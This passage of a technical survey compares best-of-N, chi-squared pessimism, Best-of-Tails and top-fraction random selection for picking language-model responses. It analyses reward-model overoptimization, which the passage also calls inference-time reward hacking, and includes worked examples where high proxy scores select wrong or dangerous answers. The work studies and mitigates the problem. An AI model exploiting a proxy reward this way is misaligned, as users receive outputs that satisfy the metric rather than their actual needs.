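Huang and colleagues say that pessimism and best-of-N with a properly tuned N performed similarly on the real tasks. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments differently, although Block worked on both papers. They say tuned best-of-N mostly did better, either by giving better answers or by needing fewer samples.

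A fairer test would choose N for best-of-N and β for pessimism on one set of problems, then compare the two rules on another. This wouldn't require extra data, because the known answers used to choose β can also determine N.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe an efficient way to choose N. The developer collects responses that have both a reward model score and a true reward, and ranks them from 0 to 1 by score. Since the rank u of the best-of-N winner has density N·u^(N−1), the expected true reward at any N is

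average over all ranks u of (true reward at rank u × N·u^(N−1))

One labelled pool therefore gives the whole curve without sampling again. Under the paper's assumptions, the curve has at most one turning point, so a simple numerical search can find the peak. The true rewards can come from a larger reward model or a language model judge that would take too much compute to run on every response.

Khalaf and colleagues tried this with the kind of models Coste and colleagues had used: a base policy with 1.4 billion parameters and reward models with 44 million. They sampled 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimization occurred, best-of-N reached the peak true reward if N was chosen well. Soft best-of-N, which picks randomly with exponential weights, also reached the peak when tuned, and stayed there at larger N. They did not test chi-squared pessimism, so there is still no comparison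 between it and best-of-N with both properly tuned.

### Choosing β in practice

The theoretical best β depends on C and ε, so in practice a developer has to find it by trial. This doesn't require new responses, because for each β the developer can solve for the threshold λ on a stored pool, calculate the probability that the rule picks each response, and add up the probabilities of the correct ones.

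Each reward model needs its own search for β, because the best value depends on the scale of the scores. *Privacy Without Regret*, a later study that follows the same experimental design, used one β for each combination of reward model and dataset.

With Mistral-7B, Huang and colleagues found that pessimism reduced overoptimization over a fairly wide range of β, but preventing it completely usually required tuning. At a fixed β, accuracy generally rose or levelled off as N grew, although it dipped slightly when β was very low. They attribute the dip to the rule falling back on the best-of-N choice, which happens most often when N is small compared with 1/β.

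A larger β also let rejection sampling accept a response after checking fewer of them. But the experiments used all 8,192 responses to find λ before checking any, so the method took more compute than the number of responses checked might suggest. A developer who wanted to reduce compute would have to estimate λ from a smaller set.

### Adjusting the caution for each prompt

A single β applies the same penalty to every prompt, although reward models may be more reliable on some prompts than others. Hsu and colleagues' method, Best-of-Tails, tries to work out from the scores themselves how cautious to be. It assumes that all scores lie between 0 and 1 and looks at how far each one falls short of 1:

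share of responses whose shortfall is at most u = u^(1/κ)

The number κ describes how strongly scores cluster near the maximum. If κ = 0.25, only one response in 10,000 scores above 0.9. If κ = 1, scores are spread evenly and 10% of responses score above 0.9. That share rises to 56% if κ = 4.

Hsu and colleagues call the tail "light" when κ is small and "heavy" when κ is large. Scores can't exceed 1, so a heavy tail here means that many responses score close to 1, whereas the term usually means that occasional values are extremely large. The terms make more sense for 1 divided by the shortfall, which becomes extremely large as a score approaches 1.

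To estimate κ, the method takes the K highest scores, where K is about √N, and compares their shortfalls with that of the next score down:

estimated κ = average of ln( shortfall of score K + 1 / shortfall of score i ), for i = 1 to K

Suppose N = 16, so K = 4. If the five highest scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90, the estimate is about 0.81. If they are 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, it is about 0.06.

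The estimate then sets α, which controls the type of penalty:

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

As before, α runs from 1 (the KL divergence) to 2 (the chi-squared divergence), and values in between give a Tsallis divergence. With κ₀ = 0.1, the value used for one of the datasets, the two examples get α values of 1.89 and 1.37. The other experiments used the median estimate across prompts as κ₀, so a typical prompt got an α of 1.5.

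Best-of-Tails is less likely to select a response with an isolated high score than its description of light tails suggests. Suppose one response out of 1,024 scores 0.99 and all the others score 0.5. That single score raises the estimate of κ to 0.12 and α to 1.55. With β = 0.01, Best-of-Tails returns the high-scoring response about 0.3% of the time, whereas exponential weights return it almost every time. This helps if the score is a mistake, but if the score is right, Best-of-Tails almost always misses the best response.

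The paper's theoretical case for caution when scores crowd near the top is weaker. The paper argues that exponential weights then allow errors to grow by a factor of up to about 1 + 1/(4β²κ). With κ = 10 and β = 0.01, this formula gives 251, but calculating the factor directly gives about 1.25, because the formula relies on an approximation that fails when β is small. The direct result is also more plausible, because 79% of responses score above 0.9 when κ = 10, so favouring high scores hardly changes the base policy's output.

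### A missing threshold

Hsu and colleagues leave the threshold λ out of chi-squared pessimism and make each weight proportional to 1 + score/β, so every response with a positive score can still be selected.

The threshold disappears in the last step of their derivation. They find the best weight for each response separately, then have to make the weights average 1. They correctly note in the appendix that adding a constant to every score achieves this, which would restore the threshold. (They say the constant must be zero or more, but for positive scores it must be negative.) The published algorithm instead divides every weight by the total. This gives a different result for chi-squared weights, although the two methods agree for exponential weights, where adding a constant to the scores multiplies every weight by the same amount.

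The experiments very probably used the version without a threshold. The paper's analysis of chi-squared pessimism defines the weights without one, and so does the Best-of-Tails algorithm at α = 2. A test that lowered β from 1 to 0.001 with 1,024 samples also supports this, because the pessimistic rule's results stayed stable, whereas the exact rule would have moved close to best-of-N.

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, these are the average scores of the selected responses:

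| β | With the threshold | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

As β approaches zero, the version without a threshold selects responses with probability proportional to their score. When the scores are evenly spread, this is equivalent to best-of-2, however many responses the developer samples. In the invented example where the top 1% of scores are mistakes, this version's chance of selecting a correct response is at most 73%, whatever the β, compared with 96% for the exact rule.

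More generally, this version can make a response at most 1/m times as likely as under the base policy, where m is the average score. The limit is 2 when the average is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.1.

### What Best-of-Tails found

Hsu and colleagues used the same four reward models and three of the same base policies (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B). They generated 4,096 responses to each problem in GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, and evaluated each rule for N from 1 to 1,024.

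Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often improved and then declined. The pessimistic rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided the decline too and was more accurate than the pessimistic rule, although its advantage depended on the models. It beat all the other rules with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH. It only matched best-of-N with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM on MMLU, and it ended up close to the pessimistic rule with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM on GSM8K.

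Hsu and colleagues conclude that chi-squared pessimism is too conservative when the reward model is reliable. But a rule that can barely beat best-of-2 on evenly spread scores would stop improving early for that reason alone. Huang and colleagues used the threshold, and their results don't show the same general problem. For example, with Mistral-7B and Llama-RM on GSM8K, pessimism raised accuracy by 57.3% and best-of-N raised it by 58.3%.

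The missing threshold also affects Best-of-Tails. On a prompt with evenly spread scores, α = 1.5 and a very small β give the same selection as best-of-3. Some of the method's benefit could therefore come from using a different effective N for each prompt. The experiments would need to include the exact chi-squared rule with a tuned β to show whether adjusting α helps.

The threshold λ can be computed in practice. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) extends chi-squared pessimism to cases where responses must also pass a safety check. Its algorithm discards responses with low safety scores, solves for λ using the rest, and samples one of them directly from the resulting probabilities. This avoids rejection sampling, which needs a fallback for when it accepts no response.

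### Larger models and open-ended tasks

The base policies in both sets of experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and the reward models had at most 8 billion. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no published test of chi-squared pessimism on much larger ones. A stronger base policy would give correct answers more often, so a cautious rule should hurt performance less. With a stronger reward model, there might be fewer mistakes for the rule to prevent.

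In *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), chi-squared pessimism again reduced the overoptimization seen with best-of-N, this time on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with 10,000 responses to each prompt. Adding random noise to best-of-N to protect privacy also reduced it, which suggests that some of the benefit may come simply from not always taking the highest score.

Evidence from open-ended tasks is more limited. Huang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B as the base policy on 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared the selected responses with ordinary ones. The researchers could test only five random sets of responses for each prompt, and the results were too noisy to show whether chi-squared pessimism or best-of-N was better.

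Hsu and colleagues ran a larger test on AlpacaFarm, a similar set of instructions, with a 1.4-billion-parameter base policy and 12,600 responses per prompt. Best-of-N eventually declined, the pessimistic rule levelled off early, and Best-of-Tails kept its gains. However, the pessimistic rule again seems to have been run without its threshold. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, which can make the same mistakes as the selecting model, so the test may have missed some of the overoptimization that people would notice.

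Overoptimization also occurs outside text. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found it in best-of-N for robot control when they used an inaccurate simulator to choose among up to 75 possible actions for a simulated robot. Picking randomly with exponential weights helped modestly, but no single setting worked best for every kind of simulator error. They did not test the chi-squared rule.

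## Is plain best-of-N already optimal when success means winning comparisons?

The guarantees so far concern average true reward, and by that standard chi-squared pessimism does better than best-of-N in the worst case. Sriraman and Block (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) argue that win rate is often a more natural standard. They prove that when success means winning comparisons, no rule can have a much better worst-case guarantee than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

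### What comparisons leave out

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would not change which response it selects, but would greatly change the squared error that the average-reward guarantees depend on.

Suppose the base policy gives three responses equally often. Their true rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the reward model scores them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The reward model ranks them perfectly, but its mean squared error is 0.19. A policy that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of 3, so the error bound √(Cε²) is 0.75, although the best response is worth only 0.2 more than the worst. Subtracting the average reward from the rewards and the average score from the scores, as Lee and colleagues do, would remove a constant error but not this one.

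Average reward has a related problem, because a comparison shows which response people prefer but not by how much. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that, with only preference data, only some form of win rate respects both people's preferences and how often a model gives each response. A developer can infer the size of a difference from how often people prefer one response to the other, but this assumes a formula linking scores to choices that people may not follow.

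### Win rate and pairwise error

To find a rule's win rate, compare the response it selects with an ordinary response from the base policy:

win rate = chance that the selected response is better + ½ × chance of a tie

The base policy has a win rate of 50% against itself. A rule that always returned one of the best 1% of responses would have a win rate of 99.5% against the base policy. Win-rate regret is the win rate of a good comparison policy minus the win rate of the selection rule being evaluated.

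Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's accuracy in the same way. For two responses drawn from the base policy, the first one's true result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The reward model's scores predict a result on the same scale. The pairwise error, η, is the average difference between the true and predicted results. In the example above, η is zero because the scores predict every comparison correctly.

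A small squared error can also come with a large pairwise error. Suppose one response in ten has a true reward of 1, and the rest have true rewards between 0 and 0.005. If every score is too high or too low by 0.01 at random, the mean squared error is only 0.0001. But the errors are larger than the differences among the poor responses, so those responses are often ranked in the wrong order, and the pairwise error is at least 20%. Confusing two of them lowers the true reward by at most 0.005, so the pairwise error overstates the problem here.

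This definition of win rate also assumes that the response with the higher true reward always wins, however small its lead. Real judges are less consistent. Under the standard formula for training reward models, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher wins only 52.5% of comparisons. Unlike the win rate in the theorems, one based on human votes therefore depends partly on the size of the lead.

### The guarantee for best-of-N

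The guarantee needs a measure of how far the good policy is from the base policy. Sriraman and Block consider the chi-squared divergence a somewhat arbitrary choice that follows from using squared error. They use the E_M-divergence instead, which can be thought of as excess probability. If p(y) is the base policy's probability of giving response y and q(y) is the good policy's, then

excess at M = sum over all responses of max(0, q(y) − M × p(y))

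The excess is the part of the good policy's probability that a rule can't reproduce when it can make each response at most M times as likely as the base policy does. If the base policy gives a good response 10% of the time and the good policy always gives it, the excess is 0.5 at M = 5 and zero at M = 10.

For any M, the proof shows that best-of-N has

win-rate regret ≤ excess at M + (M + N) × η + ½ × e^(−N/M)

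The argument has three steps:

1. Replace the good policy with the closest policy that makes no response more than M times as likely as the base policy does. This lowers the win rate by at most the excess at M. Judging the new policy by the scores instead of the true rewards changes its win rate by at most Mη, because each mistaken comparison counts at most M times as often as before.
2. Imitate that policy by choosing among N samples, as in the average-reward argument. The imitation is inexact, which costs at most ½ × e^(−N/M), and according to the reward model best-of-N does at least as well.
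3. Return to the true rewards. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as the base policy does, so the scores overstate its win rate by at most Nη.

Ignoring logarithms, the regret bound is the excess at N plus Nη. The excess is at most C/N, where C is the coverage coefficient, so a well-chosen N reduces the regret to about √(Cη). The average-reward guarantee had the same C/N term, but its error term was √(Nε²). Even with the best N, that guarantee left a gap between best-of-N and the best possible rule, but the gap almost disappears for win rate.

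### In what sense it is optimal

The matching lower bound, like the one for average reward, uses a reward model that gives every response the same score. For any selection rule, at least half of the base policy's output consists of responses whose probability the rule at most doubles. An adversary picks a small group of these responses, say 0.1% of the base policy's output, and makes them worth 1 and all others worth 0. The pairwise error is just under 0.1%.

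A policy that makes the group 16 times as likely returns it 1.6% of the time, while the rule returns it at most 0.2% of the time. Because a correct choice beats a wrong one but ties with another correct one, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the win rate by half a point. The rule's regret is therefore at least 0.7 percentage points. In general, for any rule and any pairwise error below ½, Sriraman and Block construct a problem in which the regret is at least one sixth of the smallest possible value of Mη plus the excess at M. Tuned best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound.

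Best-of-N also needs about as few samples as any rule could. Suppose the reward model is perfect, and one response in 100 is worth 1 while the rest are worth 0. When none of the samples is good, any rule that must choose among them loses 50 points of win rate compared with always giving a good response. Any such rule needs about 390 samples to keep its average loss below one point, and best-of-N needs no more than that because it picks a good response whenever there is one among the samples.

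These results concern the worst case, so another rule can still beat tuned best-of-N on a particular problem. They also assume a well-chosen N, which is as hard to find for win rate as for average reward.

The guarantee is weakest for problems with right and wrong answers. Win rate and accuracy rank selection rules identically on these problems, but the pairwise error can be large even for an excellent reward model. Two correct responses should tie, as should two wrong ones, but a reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. Each pair that should tie but doesn't counts as half an error. The pairwise error would therefore be at least 25% even if every correct response scored higher than every wrong one, and Nη would reach 1 by N = 4. For a benchmark like GSM8K, the guarantee is useful only if the developer first converts the scores into predictions of right or wrong.

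### Too many samples still hurt

The Nη term grows without limit, so best-of-N can still overoptimize. An example with three groups of responses shows this. It follows the construction that Sriraman and Block use to compare selection rules:

| Group | Share of the base policy's responses | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |

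The reward model correctly ranks the good responses above the ordinary ones. Its only ranking mistake is to put the bad responses first, which affects about 0.2% of pairs. A policy that always gave a good response would have a win rate of 95%.

Best-of-N's win rate peaks at 90.6% with 38 samples. With fewer samples, it too often finds no good response. With 1,000, it returns a bad response 63% of the time and its win rate falls to 35%. At N = 38, the proof bounds regret at about 11 percentage points, while the actual regret is 4.5 points. At N = 1,000, the bound is too large to rule out any amount of regret.

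### Choosing at random from the top

Sriraman and Block propose a variant that separates the number of samples from the limit on how strongly selection can favour a response. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

average score − maximum possible score × excess of the policy at M

Making a response more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy adds to the excess. The penalty for this is at least as large as any possible gain in score, so exceeding that limit never helps. An optimal policy therefore gives the highest-scoring responses M times their original probability until the probabilities add up to 1. These responses make up the top 1/M of the base policy's output, and every other response gets a probability of zero.

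In practice, the rule has four steps:

1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Rank them by score, breaking ties at random.
3. Keep the top N/M, rounded up.
4. Return one of those at random.

With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the rule picks at random from the top 50 responses. If N is no larger than M, the rule keeps only the top response, as best-of-N does. The method is simpler than chi-squared pessimism because it doesn't require rejection sampling or solving for a threshold.

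When no two scores are exactly equal, the constants in the proof give

win-rate regret ≤ 2 × (excess at M + Mη) + 1/(N + 1)

For a fixed M, the guarantee never weakens as N grows, because the only term that contains N shrinks. The last term comes from using a sample to estimate where the top 1/M begins, and it quickly becomes small. If the reward model's ranking were perfect, the rule with M = 20 would have a win rate of 95.2% with 20 samples, 97.45% with 1,000 and 97.5% in the limit.

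A developer still has to choose M. In the three-group example with a very large N, the rule's win rate is 94.1% at M = 10, when the top 10% contains exactly the good and bad responses, and 93.2% at M = 20. At M = 5, half of the responses it chooses from are ordinary, and the rate falls to 70%. At M = 1,000, it chooses only among bad responses and almost never wins. A stable guarantee is therefore of little use if M is badly chosen, and the same is true of β. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where developers don't need the guarantee to hold as N grows. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the variant on a language model.

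The rule has the same form as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 for AI agents whose goals may be badly specified. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, describes an agent that picks at random from the top 10% of actions in some trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. The agent's expected harm is at most ten times that of following the distribution, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely. Taylor also showed that quantilizers can behave poorly when they make repeated decisions or when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

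### A stronger opponent

Many benchmarks compare responses with those of a strong model, such as GPT-4, rather than with the base policy's own. The theorems extend to this case if no response is more than L times as likely under the opponent as under the base policy. The errors then count up to L times as much. For the rule that chooses from the top 1/M, the 1/N term also becomes √(M/N). With M = 10 and N = 1,000, this raises the term from 0.001 to 0.1.

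L could be very large for a much stronger opponent, because that opponent may often generate responses that the base policy almost never would. The guarantee would then be useless, even if best-of-N did well in practice.

### Where chi-squared pessimism loses

Chi-squared pessimism weights each response by how far its score is above the threshold λ, which hurts its performance in the three-group example. The best setting, β = 0.0109, puts λ at zero, which barely excludes the ordinary responses. A bad response then scores 1 above the threshold and a good one only 0.1 above it, so the bad response gets ten times the weight.

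Good responses are 99 times as common as bad ones, but after this weighting the rule returns a bad response 9.2% of the time. Choosing at random from the top 10% weights both groups equally and returns a bad response only 1% of the time. These are the results for the whole example, with a very large N for the last two rules:

| Rule | Good | Bad | Ordinary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, N = 38 | 94.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 90.6% |
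| Best-of-N, N = 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0% | 35.0% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 94.1% |
| Chi-squared pessimism, β = 0.0109 | 90.8% | 9.2% | 0% | 86.3% |

Changing β doesn't help. A smaller β raises the threshold, which makes the bad responses' advantage even larger. At λ = 0.05, a bad response gets 19 times the weight of a good one. A larger β lowers the threshold below zero, which gives the ordinary responses weight again.

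Chi-squared pessimism has a regret of 8.7 percentage points here, about nine times that of choosing at random from the top 10%. Sriraman and Block prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large in examples of this kind, even with the best β for each example. But the score gap has to be large. If the good responses scored 0.9 instead of 0.1, the ranking would be the same, and chi-squared pessimism with its best β would reach 94.0%, almost matching the random choice from the top 10%. Replacing each score with its rank would have about the same effect. Chi-squared pessimism therefore does poorly here because it relies on the size of score differences when the reward model gets only their direction right.

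### Why both theories can be right

All of this is consistent with the proof that chi-squared pessimism is optimal for average reward. That guarantee depends on squared error, which is very large in the three-group example. The good responses are worth 1 but score only 0.1, and the ordinary ones are worth 0.5 but score 0. The mean squared error is 0.31, and √(Cε²) is about 1.8. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee holds however large the loss is.

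The example depends more on how the theory measures error than on how it measures success. Chi-squared pessimism also has the lower average true reward here, 0.91 compared with 0.99 for the random choice from the top 10%. Even a developer who cares about average reward could therefore prefer the simpler rule if the reward model ranks responses well but the scale of its scores is unreliable.

The choice of success measure matters more when a few responses are far better than the rest. Suppose 98% of a base policy's responses are worth 0, 1% are worth 0.01, and 1% are worth 1. The reward model ranks the responses worth 0.01 above those worth 1 but otherwise ranks everything correctly, so it gets only 0.02% of pairs wrong.

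With 1,000 samples, best-of-N almost always returns a slightly useful response. Its win rate is 98.5%, compared with 99.5% for a policy that always gives an excellent response. The reward model's error lowers the win rate by one percentage point, but it lowers the average reward by 0.99 out of a possible 1.

Best-of-N looks better under the newer theory because success is measured by win rate instead of average reward. Average reward is difficult to guarantee when rare responses carry much of the available reward. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, even a tiny pairwise error and good coverage can't guarantee any bound on the loss of average reward. Confusing a rare excellent response with one that is merely better than most has little effect on win rate, because both beat nearly everything the base policy generates.

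### When the size of a failure matters

Win rate suits a chat assistant whose developer wants people to prefer its replies and has only their comparisons to learn from. Average reward fits better when the size of a difference matters, as with the share of software tests a program passes, the money a plan saves or the harm a mistake causes.

Suppose one selection rule returns a reply that beats 95% of ordinary replies on 99% of prompts, but gives dangerous medical advice on the other 1%. Another rule always returns a safe reply that beats 93% of ordinary ones. The first rule has the higher win rate, about 94%, because a dangerous reply counts as one loss, the same as a clumsy one. If one dangerous reply does as much harm as 99 good replies do good, the first rule has no net benefit on average and the second is clearly better.

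Collecting more comparisons wouldn't reveal this difference. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no method using only comparisons between responses can reliably identify the model people would prefer overall. Such data can't show whether fixing a factual error on one prompt is worth more than improving the style on another. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better responses, and found that adding this information to training improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. A developer who wants to limit serious failures would need similar information about how bad they are, or would have to set the penalty for each kind of failure directly.
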